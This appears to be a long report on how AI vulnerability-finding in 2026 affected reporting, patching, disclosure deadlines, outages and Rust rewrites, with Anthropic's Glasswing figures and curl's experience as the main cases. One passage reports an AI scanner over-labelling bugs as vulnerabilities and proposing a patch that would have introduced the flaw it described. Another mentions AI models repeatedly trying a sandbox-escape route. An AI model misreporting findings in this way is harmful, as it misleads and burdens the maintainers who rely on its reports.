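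Another approach is to measure how often two searchers find the same flaw. Suppose two researchers independently find 100 flaws each in a program. If 50 flaws are on both lists, there are probably about 200 that people with their methods could find (100 × 100 / 50). If only one is on both lists, the total is closer to 10,000. Searchers tend to notice the same easy flaws and look in the same well-known places, so this calculation usually underestimates the total.

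Different teams do sometimes find the same flaw. VulnCheck describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger for which the maintainers had released a fix before they got Anthropic's report. The ledger then listed 202 fixed flaws, so if the 18 are among them, somebody else found about 9% of the fixed flaws first. Part of that overlap comes from delay. Anthropic had thousands of findings waiting for review, and the longer a report waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the flaw.

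Anthropic also keeps finding flaws it has already found. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because many duplicated other findings on the list. It doesn't give the number of duplicates. A rising share of repeats within one project would be one of the better signs that a model had found most of what it could there. Across hundreds of projects, the repeats may just reflect poor record-keeping, since one mistake can cause crashes in several places and look like several flaws.

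The most striking overlap came at Pwn2Own Berlin, a May 2026 contest where researchers attack fully updated software for prizes. OpenAI had found a Firefox flaw with GPT-5.5 during safety tests, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the contest. According to OpenAI, the fix led five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw, and nobody broke into the browser. Several human teams seem to have been relying on a flaw that Mythos Preview's April search had apparently not removed, if it was in the code by then.

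One contest is weak evidence, and the teams may also have had other reasons to withdraw. But it suggests that the total number of bugs may matter less than it seems. Skilled attackers want a flaw that works reliably and gets them deep into the system, and perhaps only a few of Firefox's hundreds of bugs do both. Defenders who find those few could thwart many attackers long before finding every bug. Blocking a whole method of attack can sometimes work even better. Mozilla had earlier locked certain internal objects in Firefox because researchers kept using them to escape the sandbox, and its logs from 2026 show AI models trying the same route many times without success.

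## From a reported flaw to a released fix

Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that progress in software security was now limited by how quickly people could verify, report and patch the many flaws AI was finding, rather than by how quickly flaws could be found. If so, unrepaired flaws should pile up, and sending developers more reports should not lead to many more fixes. Published data allow a rough test of both predictions for the first half of the work, which ends when a developer releases a fix.

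### Which steps AI speeds up

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes openly about its security work, and his posts show the load on developers. In September 2025, a team of seven handled three or four reports a week (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025). In October 2026, about ten reports a day came in over one weekend and the days after it (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 2026). That is roughly twenty times the earlier rate, though perhaps only for a short time.

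Each report has to go through several steps, and AI helps with some much more than with others.

**Validation.** AI tools now often attach a test that triggers the reported problem, so an engineer no longer has to work out how to reproduce it. The engineer still has to judge whether the problem could hurt anyone. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg complains that many new reports rely on combinations of options that no real program is likely to use.

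**Removing duplicates.** Anthropic sent maintainers many duplicate reports, even though AI ought to be good at comparing them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 8 October the company had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. On 2 November it lowered the count to 3,225 after discovering that many repeated its other findings. About a third of the unreviewed reports may therefore have given maintainers more to read without telling them anything new.

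**Finding the owner.** Someone responsible for the code has to respond to the report, and a better model does not make busy volunteers respond sooner. By 2 November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic still counted, leaving 29% without a recorded reply.

**Writing and testing the fix.** AI can draft a fix in moments, but someone has to check that it works, breaks nothing else and doesn't miss a similar mistake nearby. AI helps with this check too, but often late. Stenberg describes researchers who use their models to look for gaps in each new curl fix after it is published, when attackers can do the same.

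**Release.** For a confirmed vulnerability, curl's developers also write a public notice and work out which versions contain the flaw. They considered skipping these steps for the least serious vulnerabilities, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so somebody else could issue a CVE number anyway.

### What Anthropic's ledger counts

Anthropic keeps the best public record of this process, which covers flaws its models find in open-source software. A dashboard gives totals for each stage, and a ledger lists individual flaws. A flaw first appears in the ledger as a cryptographic fingerprint, which lets Anthropic prove later what it had found without revealing the flaw now. People have calculated very different success rates from these records.

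| Date in 2026 | Fixed | Out of | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 75 | 530 | High- and critical-severity flaws reported to maintainers |
| 22 May | 97 | 1,596 | All flaws reported to maintainers |
| 2 November | 217 | 37,966 | Ledger entries marked fixed, out of all candidate flaws |
| 2 November | 629 | 5,087 | Flaws with a released fix, out of all reported to maintainers |

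*Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) repeated the last pair of numbers on 30 November. Both match the 2 November dashboard, so the article does not add a newer count.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the harshest assessment. It compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". There are good objections to both numbers.

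The 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Maintainers can fix only the flaws they know about, and they had released fixes for 12% of those reported to them, compared with the 0.6% that VulnCheck's figures imply. The 629 fixes are 1.7% of all candidates, which is a reasonable measure of the whole process, including Anthropic's part in it, but not of the maintainers' performance.

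The 217 is almost certainly too low. It covers only ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). According to Poireault, the ledger contains 4,866 other reported flaws. Adding the 217 makes 5,083, four short of the dashboard's 5,087. The two records therefore show almost the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic, and differ only on whether about 400 of them have a fix.

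Poor record-keeping seems to explain the ledger's lower count of fixes better than a deliberate delay does. Anthropic might be waiting to mark a flaw as fixed until users have had time to install the update, but its policy allows 45 days for that before it publishes full details. According to Garrity, the dashboard already showed 421 fixes around the end of August, and more than two months later the ledger still showed 217. Poor record-keeping would also undermine VulnCheck's most striking figure, that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, since the dashboard gained 208 over about the same period.

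The ledger also lists roughly 1,650 duplicates, which Anthropic defines as repeats of its own findings. The repeats are wasteful, but they don't support VulnCheck's reading that other people found the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products, which may explain the tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong.

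VulnCheck is right that few of the flaws have been fixed. In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. In May, Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of fixes: most reports were still within the usual 90 days, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people making repairs were already overloaded.

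The first reason no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share must be lower because some fixes went to later reports. Unannounced fixes could raise it, but they would have to be very common to make a large difference.

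The ledger also leaves out most of what Project Glasswing's partners do. When a company such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and privately fixes a flaw in its own product, the ledger records neither the flaw nor the fix, so it cannot show whether the programme as a whole is working.

### Where the flaws pile up

Flaws are accumulating in at least two places, and the larger backlog is at Anthropic. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws after six months of scanning. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, or about 1,000 a month. From late August to early November, the models added more than 5,000 candidates a month.

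Anthropic acknowledges that, even after review, it is holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by 2 November, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers after such a review. Some of the other confirmed flaws were already known, and Anthropic may have reported some by another route.

The second pile is about 4,450 reported flaws for which maintainers had not yet released a fix. It is the better test of the bottleneck claim because the total number of flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers more than tripled between 22 May, when Openwall recorded the first totals, and 2 November. Maintainers released about 24 fixes a week between May and late August, and about 21 a week from then until November.

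The number of fixes stayed roughly flat, as the bottleneck claim predicts. If a shortage of reports had been holding maintainers back, fixes should have risen with the number of reports. The later reports may have been less urgent, since more of them went out without a review, and fixes for the newest ones will take time to appear. Still, a large rise in fixes should have begun to show within five months.

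Checking reports more carefully before sending them may get more flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning service that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and he says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits the checks his team makes before it sends a report. His service sent an average of eight reports per project and Anthropic sent seven and a half, so the number of reports cannot explain the difference in their fix rates. But he is promoting his own service, and he may have chosen more responsive projects.

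### Volunteers and large companies

OSS Scanner, Anthropic's new scanning service, skips the human review and sends its findings directly to open-source projects that sign up. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A curl maintainer signed the project up at the end of October, days after Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded.

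On 5 November the scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. VulnCheck reported four days later that the project had rejected 19 of the 34 it had published. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, later gave a verdict on all 45:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong.

VulnCheck doubted the 94.2% accuracy rate on Anthropic's dashboard because of the interim result, but that rate covers findings that outside firms have reviewed, and OSS Scanner's findings haven't had that review. The final verdict is also hard to reduce to one rate, because the scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only 11%. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that the scanner labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had also recently raised its standard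 for what counts as a vulnerability.

Curl's developers had dealt with 30 of the 41 problems by 18 November, less than two weeks after the reports came in. Volunteers can evidently work fast, but most of that effort went into bugs that no user had ever run into, which left less time for more serious ones. Counting fixes can therefore overstate how much safer the software has become. Stenberg is considering leaving the scheme if the findings stay this trivial.

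Some of Stenberg's readers think he should ignore reports made with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that these reports are now typically accurate, and that pretending real flaws don't exist would betray curl's users. Giving up the scanner would not stop the reports either, since he expects that others with good AI tools would have found and reported the same problems.

Large companies have managed much bigger increases. Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its July 2026 release and more than 1,400 in October. The October total was higher than that of any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic's May update. The June surge in severe flaws disclosed by large organisations (about 1,300,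 according to Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs*, 2026) must also partly reflect repairs, since companies usually disclose a flaw in their own product when they have a fix.

These companies own their code and pay people to maintain it, so they don't have to track down a volunteer or negotiate an embargo with an outsider. Anthropic gives the same explanation for why customers of its scanning product, Claude Security, patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did that spring.

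The bottleneck claim is therefore too broad. Many volunteer projects can't repair flaws as fast as AI finds them, but at large companies, finding more flaws has led to many more fixes. Outsiders can't see the companies' backlogs, so they can't tell whether Microsoft's 1,400 fixes were out of, say, 1,500 known flaws, which would be excellent, or 10,000, which would be worrying.

### Patches written by AI

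If the bottleneck AI has created is in writing fixes, AI could in principle remove it too. The systems in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge repaired about four out of every five planted flaws they found. That is a promising rate for fully automatic repair, though planted flaws may be easier to fix than real ones.

The curl reports are a harder test because the maintainers had to be willing to maintain any patch they accepted. Many of the 45 reports came with a suggested patch. In 2026, as in earlier years, a person who knew the program decided whether to accept each one. Stenberg doesn't give a percentage, but he found a few of the suggestions almost exactly right. More often, somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

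In the one report that was completely wrong, the scanner's suggested change would have replaced correct code and created the vulnerability the report described. One case in 45 is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 12%. But even a 1% rate would mean about 50 harmful suggestions among 5,000 reports, so maintainers can't safely accept the suggestions without reading them.

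A patch is harder to check than a flaw. For the invented document server, one crash is enough to prove that an overlong file name overwrites memory. Suppose an AI repairs the server by cutting every name to 256 characters. The crash disappears and the existing tests pass. But two names that differ only after the 256th character become identical, so one department's report silently replaces another's. To notice this, a reviewer has to know how people use the server.

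More patches also mean more reviewing, and at curl AI has increased the number of patches without making them much easier to accept. AI-assisted code submissions rose steeply in the autumn of 2026, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. In response, the project limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

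The shortage of experienced reviewers also limits how much funding can help. In August Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for its models to help secure open-source software. It had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. Credits pay for more AI work, which helps a project that lacks tools, but curl mainly lacks experienced people with time to review. Donations that pay maintainers' wages would probably help such a project more.

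### How long to keep a flaw secret

Finders who report a flaw privately usually set a deadline, after which they will publish it whether or not a fix exists. The industry convention is 90 days. Without a deadline, a developer could leave the flaw open indefinitely while users knew nothing about it. If the developer releases a fix before the deadline, finders typically wait about 45 days after the release before giving full details, so that users have time to install it.

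In November Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter periods for flaws that it reports from 1 January 2027.

| Event | Current period | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Asking an outside coordinator for help if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
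| Giving full technical details after a fix | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic argues that the old periods rested on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic reports that as models improve, a flaw found by one is more likely to be found by another, though it gives no rate.

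The researcher reported the document server's flaw on 2 March, and the company released the fix 43 days later, on 14 April. If the flaw is serious and a 30-day deadline applies, the details become public on 1 April, 13 days before the fix.

Suppose first that criminals had an exploit by 21 March, as in the earlier example of a leak. If the deadline makes the company release its fix on 1 April, the bank, which needs two days to install it, is exposed for 13 days instead of 26. The hospital, which needs 61 days, is exposed for 72 days instead of 85.

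Now suppose no attacker knew of the flaw and the company can't finish the fix before 14 April. Criminals learn the details on 1 April and have an exploit five days later, when there is still no fix to install. The bank is exposed for 10 days instead of none, and the hospital for 69 instead of 56. Either could limit the damage by isolating the server or switching it off, but only if it could manage without the server.

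The hospital gains 13 days in the first case and loses 13 in the second. So the shorter deadline helps if attackers often find the same flaws and developers can speed up when pressed, but hurts if developers are already working as fast as they can.

The evidence on whether maintainers can patch flaws within 30 days is not reassuring. In May Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones. Several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A shorter deadline will probably work well at companies with paid security teams, and worse at projects where a few volunteers are already behind.

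Anthropic has tried to soften the effect. It will include a patch or a workaround where it can, and will agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. It will also negotiate longer deadlines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as OSS Scanner's. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the company did not say which deadline those findings follow. This is a large gap, because 63% of the reports Anthropic counted in November had gone out without an outside check.

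An early trial of the policy begins before January. Anthropic has not published some serious flaws that are already past the current 90-day deadline. On 16 November it gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days, after which it will put the reports on its dashboard. If many of the flaws are still unfixed in mid-December, attackers will get a list of them.

Since 26 October, curl has gone further by asking researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public from the start. It keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of the reports it received over the last few years fell below high severity. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes before release. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws, and sees no way to avoid it.

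## From a released fix to a protected system

A released fix doesn't protect a machine until somebody installs it. In the invented example, the clinic was no safer after the document server's maker published its update on 14 April, and probably less safe, because attackers could study the update. Installation depends on millions of separate owners, so no software company or AI developer can speed it up alone.

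### What an organisation has to do

An organisation first has to know that it runs the affected software, which is why the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre puts a complete list of systems at the top of its advice. Organisations usually look for known flaws by scanning their networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* quotes Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust, who says that scans take place monthly, or at best weekly, and in some cases only quarterly. An organisation that scans monthly takes about 15 days on average to find out which of its machines have a new flaw.

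Staff then rank the flaw against all the others, test the update on a copy of the system, find a time when the system can be down, install the update and check that it took effect. The hospital's 61 days might consist of 20 until the next scan, 12 in the queue, 14 of testing and 15 until a planned outage. If an AI could do the testing in one day, the update would be ready on day 33 instead of day 46. But if the hospital allows one outage every 30 days, and the last was on day 31, it would still install the update on day 61.

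Installing the fix also does not remove an intruder who is already inside. In some cases, CISA (2026) therefore requires American federal agencies to check whether someone broke in before they installed the fix.

Browsers and phones avoid most of this work because the maker sends the update and the device installs it, often overnight. If an update fails, one user usually loses a little time. Business software is harder to update automatically because organisations adapt it and connect it to other programs, and a failed update can stop payroll or disrupt a hospital ward. Firewalls and other network devices are especially hard to update because restarting one can disconnect everyone who relies on it. But they are exposed to the internet, so they often need the fix soonest.

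Fixes for components bundled into other products take longer to reach customers. After the component's developers release a fix, the maker of each product has to include it in an update before customers can install it. Two such components needed urgent fixes in autumn 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, in October, and that in November the start-up Calif said it had used AI to help find one in Java. About 90% of the Fortune 500 use Java, according to a New York Times report that Hendrix and Faler cite. A company that updates its own copy of Java can still have old copies inside products from a dozen suppliers.

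### How long installation takes

The best recent figures cover the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organisations have the most reason to fix quickly. The more than 13,000 organisations in Verizon's 2026 breach report fully remediated only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to deal with, up from 11.

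The security firm Qualys, which supplied remediation data for Verizon's report, gives a median of just 9 days from detection to repair. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine separately. Verizon's 43 days seems to measure how long an organisation takes to fix a flaw on every affected machine, so one forgotten machine can make a large difference. If each machine has a 91% chance of getting the fix, independently of the others, an organisation with ten affected machines has only a 39% chance of fixing them all (0.91^10).

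The 9-day median makes the situation look much better than it is. A survival curve shows why, by plotting the share of instances still open after each number of days. If organisations closed instances at a constant rate with a median of 9 days, the share open after t days would be:

S(t) = 2^(−t/9)

The table compares this with the 2025 data. The day 7 figure comes from Security Point Break (2026), and the others come from Abbasi.

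| Time since CISA listed the flaw | Open at a constant rate | Open in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 58% | 60–70% |
| 28 days | 12% | 35% |
| Long tail | Almost 0% | 9% |

The comparison is approximate because the 9 days are counted from detection, while the curve starts at CISA's listing. But the two columns are close after a week and far apart after a month, so the difference is mostly in the slow cases. How long those take doesn't affect the median, which would still be 9 days if organisations never fixed the slowest third.

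The average time an instance stays open equals the area under the curve. At the constant rate, it would be 13 days. In the real data, the 9% of instances in the tail would alone add 33 days to the average if they stayed open for a year (0.09 × 365). For Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) counted 33,000 exposure-days, the total time that affected machines stayed open. About 80% of that exposure fell outside the initial burst of patching that managers' dashboards record.

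Abbasi blames the growing workload for the worse results in 2025. Qualys recorded 527 million instances that year, up from 296 million in 2024. His figures imply that organisations closed about 343 million of them within 28 days, compared with 216 million the year before. That is nearly 60% more, but a smaller share of the total. Some of the growth in instances may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

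He also raises the possibility, from Verizon's report, that patching may have reached a "speed of light", a limit that more staff and tools cannot overcome while people must approve each step. Qualys sells automation, and its data only partly support this. The share of vulnerabilities still open at day 28 fell from about 45% in 2022 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 35%. That looks more like a process that improved until the workload jumped than one stuck at a fixed limit.

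Ordinary flaws probably stay open longer than known exploited ones. In an older analysis of flaws of all kinds, Tenable found that 73% were still present after 30 days and about 54% after 120, though most were gone within a year. The figures exclude flaws that organisations never fixed, so the true shares were higher.

Verizon's data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so organisations were already falling behind before the large AI searches began.

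### The patch wave

Britain's NCSC expected those searches to make the workload much heavier. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, published on 1 May 2026, its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, blamed the coming wave on technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations prefer short-term gains to resilient products. He advised them to start with systems that face the internet and work inwards. He also recommended switching on automatic updates, including for embedded devices, and using "hot patching", which repairs a program while it runs, wherever this would not disrupt the service.

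The wave of patches included large releases from Microsoft and other companies, and the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Few organisations can hire on the scale of Bank of America, which brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, as Hendrix and Faler note.

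Counts of fixes exaggerate the work of installing them. Microsoft puts many fixes into one package, so its 1,400 fixes in October did not require 1,400 installations on each machine. On 9 November, The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Even if he is right, organisations that take months to install a fix will still be installing those patches well into 2027.

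### Whether patching caused the November outages

A series of failures between 12 and 17 November 2026 led many people to ask whether the rush to patch was breaking things. The table gives the reported causes of six of them, mainly from Hochstein's (2026) *Incidents in the news*.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | "Latent defect" in a network fix |
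| 13 November | US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Overloaded network, possibly set off by a new router |
| 13 November | Workday, a payroll software company | Backup site wrote to live databases |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in the bank's own hardware systems |
| 17 November | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Patch for the PHP flaws |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |

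Microsoft's failure disrupted email in more than 70 countries for almost a day, and the FAA stopped flights across the United States for over four hours. The government and most of the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack.

Only the NSA's outage has been explicitly linked to security patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. The agency cited scheduled routine maintenance, which fits his account because maintenance includes installing patches.

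In the other cases, the evidence is much thinner. Microsoft did not say what its network fix was for. It had been deploying the fix since the summer, so a last-minute rush in November cannot explain the defect. The FAA's contractor was installing equipment. Hochstein mentions reports that bank executives told Congress the outages were related to fixing vulnerabilities, but JPMorgan publicly mentioned only a bug. Senator Mark Warner saw "good reason to believe" that efforts to make systems safer had caused the disruptions.

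Mark Giles, research director at the company that runs the outage tracker Downdetector, thinks the timing was mostly coincidence. Downdetector records slightly more than one large American outage a week, and it recorded four that week (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*). If large outages happened at random at a rate of 1.1 a week, there would be a week with four or more about once a year. Large outages have also become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years.

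Giles's data don't show what caused the outages, because Downdetector counts public complaints and doesn't record why a service failed. It would also miss most failures in internal networks such as the NSA's. Still, hurried patching probably caused one of these outages, but there is little evidence that it caused the whole cluster. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP work led to some other limited outages and delays, which may be more typical of the damage.

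### Speed against breakage

Most of the November failures with a known cause began with a change, not necessarily a security patch. More patches mean more changes. If an organisation installs 50 updates a month and each has a 2% chance of causing an outage, it should expect one outage a month. With 100 updates it should expect two, unless it tests them better or combines them.

Testing an update reduces the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open for longer. Suppose an untested update has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs £50,000, and a week of testing lowers the chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves £750 on average. If a break-in would cost £2 million, the week of testing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1 in 2,700 chance of a break-in. The added risk may be that low for a server that only a few staff can reach, but this is unlikely for one on the open internet when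 criminals already have an exploit.

How soon to install an update also depends on whether an outage could kill someone. A hospital might reasonably test a ventilator update for weeks but install an update to its website software immediately, even if both come from the same maker. AI adds a reason to install both sooner, because attackers need less time to turn a fix into an exploit, but it doesn't make a failed update less harmful.

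Many organisations compromise by updating a few machines first and watching them before they update the rest. If the update breaks something, the damage is limited to those machines, and the organisation can go back to the old version. This works well for faults that appear quickly. It would probably not have caught Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden for months, and no organisation can test every security fix for that long.

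### Official deadlines

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced its old patching rules for American federal agencies, which had mostly allowed about two weeks for serious or known exploited flaws. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* lists four criteria in the new rules:

- The affected system is reachable from the internet.
- An attacker can fully automate the exploit.
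- The flaw lets an attacker take control of the system.
- Attackers are already using the flaw.

If a flaw meets all four, agencies have three days to fix it and must check for a break-in. For other flaws, they have 14 or 60 days, or can wait until the next system upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. The agencies had 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting these deadlines.

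Under the rules, agencies must fix a few flaws much faster but can take longer over the rest. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days, and 60% could wait for an upgrade. This is a sensible use of limited staff time, since attackers use so few flaws. But that agency may not be typical, and if the number of disclosed flaws doubles, the number of urgent ones will double too. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. His doubts seem justified, since the median time for full repair in Verizon's sample was 43 days.

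Private companies don't have to follow CISA's rules. Adkins explains in *How quickly should you install security updates?* that Britain's Cyber Essentials certification scheme allows 14 days for critical and high-risk fixes. On 1 December 2026, after AI models took over the practice network Zero Energy, the NCSC called on organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

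Criminals had an exploit for the document server five days after the fix was released. A hospital that took the full 14 days allowed to patch would be exposed for nine days, while one that met the three-day deadline would not be exposed. If AI let criminals build the exploit in one day, the three-day deadline would still allow two days of exposure, and only an organisation that patched within hours would avoid exposure.

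### Protection without a fix

When an organisation cannot install a fix in time, or no fix exists, it can still make the flaw harder to reach. The NCSC's first priority in December was to remove internet access from every system that doesn't need it. Many of the systems that do need it can sit behind a login service or a company's private network, so that strangers cannot connect to them.

The NCSC is stricter about old systems. An organisation that cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system should plan to replace or remove it, and until then should assume that attackers may already be inside. This advice is hard to follow when the system is essential and replacing it takes years.

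A blocking rule is a narrower measure. The hospital could put a filter in front of its document server to reject any file name longer than 256 characters. Staff could add or remove the rule in minutes without changing the server. But someone has to understand the flaw well enough to write the rule, and a rule that covers only the upload page fails if names can reach the faulty routine another way. Blocking rules are therefore best for gaining a few days to test the real fix.

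Dividing a network into separate parts limits how far an intruder can get, and monitoring gives staff a chance to respond. NCSC New Zealand recommends that organisations review both detection and containment as AI keeps finding new flaws. These measures also have drawbacks. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), from the law firm Clyde & Co, notes that temporary protections can involve business decisions as much as technical ones. Someone needs the authority to take a booking system offline on a Friday night, and an organisation that first discusses this during an attack may lose hours it needed to respond.

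Some weaknesses can't be fixed by updating a single program. In early December 2026, American officials urged a faster switch away from some current cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. Replacing a cryptographic method can mean changing every component that relies on it, and two systems can use the new method together only once both support it. An organisation that has finished its own changes may therefore have to keep the old method running for a supplier that hasn't.

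## Rewriting old code and writing safer new code

Patches and blocking rules deal with flaws one at a time, while a rewrite in a memory-safe language removes a class of them. Rewriting a large program used to take skilled engineers years, but AI has made the translation itself much faster.

### What a memory-safe language prevents

Besides the overlong file name in the invented document server, another common kind of memory error is the use-after-free. Suppose the server reserves memory for each open file and releases it when the user closes the file, but one routine keeps the old address. The server then stores another user's login details at that address. If the first user can make the routine run again, it may read or change those details.

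C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid such mistakes. In Rust, each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) tracks which parts of the program may still use it. The compiler would not build the server if the routine could still use the old address. Rust catches the overlong file name by checking the length as the program runs.

Programmers can mark a block of Rust code as "unsafe", which permits some operations that the compiler can't check. They mostly need this to control hardware or to call libraries written in C. Arvinte and Cornelius of Intel write in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (2026) that Rust's full guarantee applies only if neither the program nor anything it depends on uses unsafe code.

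Memory errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The share across all software is lower, because many programs already use memory-safe languages such as Java. Those programs can still have serious flaws. After 2021, attackers broke into systems around the world through Log4j, a Java library.

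Rewriting a program in Rust does not prevent errors of logic, access control or configuration. A document server written in Rust could still delete the wrong report, show staff another department's files, or run with a default password that nobody changed. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced many of its basic tools with Rust versions. The new tools have had 44 security advisories, none about memory errors, according to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026).

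### Android's record with new code

One strategy is to write new code in a safe language and leave most of the old code alone. Google has done this with Android since 2019, and its results are the best long-run evidence for the strategy. ThreatDown gives 223 memory-safety flaws for 2019 and 85 for 2022, and The Hacker News (2025) reports fewer than 50 for 2024. These flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities between 2019 and 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time.

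The number of flaws in Android fell by at least 26% a year between 2019 and 2024, although Android still contained a lot of old C and C++. The number can fall because people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code. Suppose a program has 1,000 undiscovered memory flaws, its developers remove a fifth of the remaining ones each year, and new C++ code adds 200 a year. The number stays at 1,000. If the developers write all new code in Rust instead, 800 are left after one year and 328 after five, even if nobody rewrites the old code in Rust.

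Google still writes C++. Vander Stoep shows that Rust only slightly overtook it in 2025 in net lines added to Android by Google's own developers. Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release, while its C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. One case is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even if the expected number were five or six, the density would be about 900 times lower than in C and C++. However, the Rust code is newer, so researchers have had less time to search it.

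The falling share of memory flaws overstates the improvement in Android's security as a whole. If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 other flaws in 2019. That number must have grown by 2024 unless there were 22 or fewer memory flaws that year, which is well below the reported "fewer than 50".

A more important reason to doubt that old code can be left to age is that people found only the flaws their methods could detect each year. AI has since found flaws more than 20 years old in heavily tested programs. Android's November 2026 update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That total includes all kinds of flaws, so it doesn't show that memory errors have risen again. But the series up to 2025 ends before the large AI searches began, so it may understate how many flaws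 the old code had.

### Plans to translate old code

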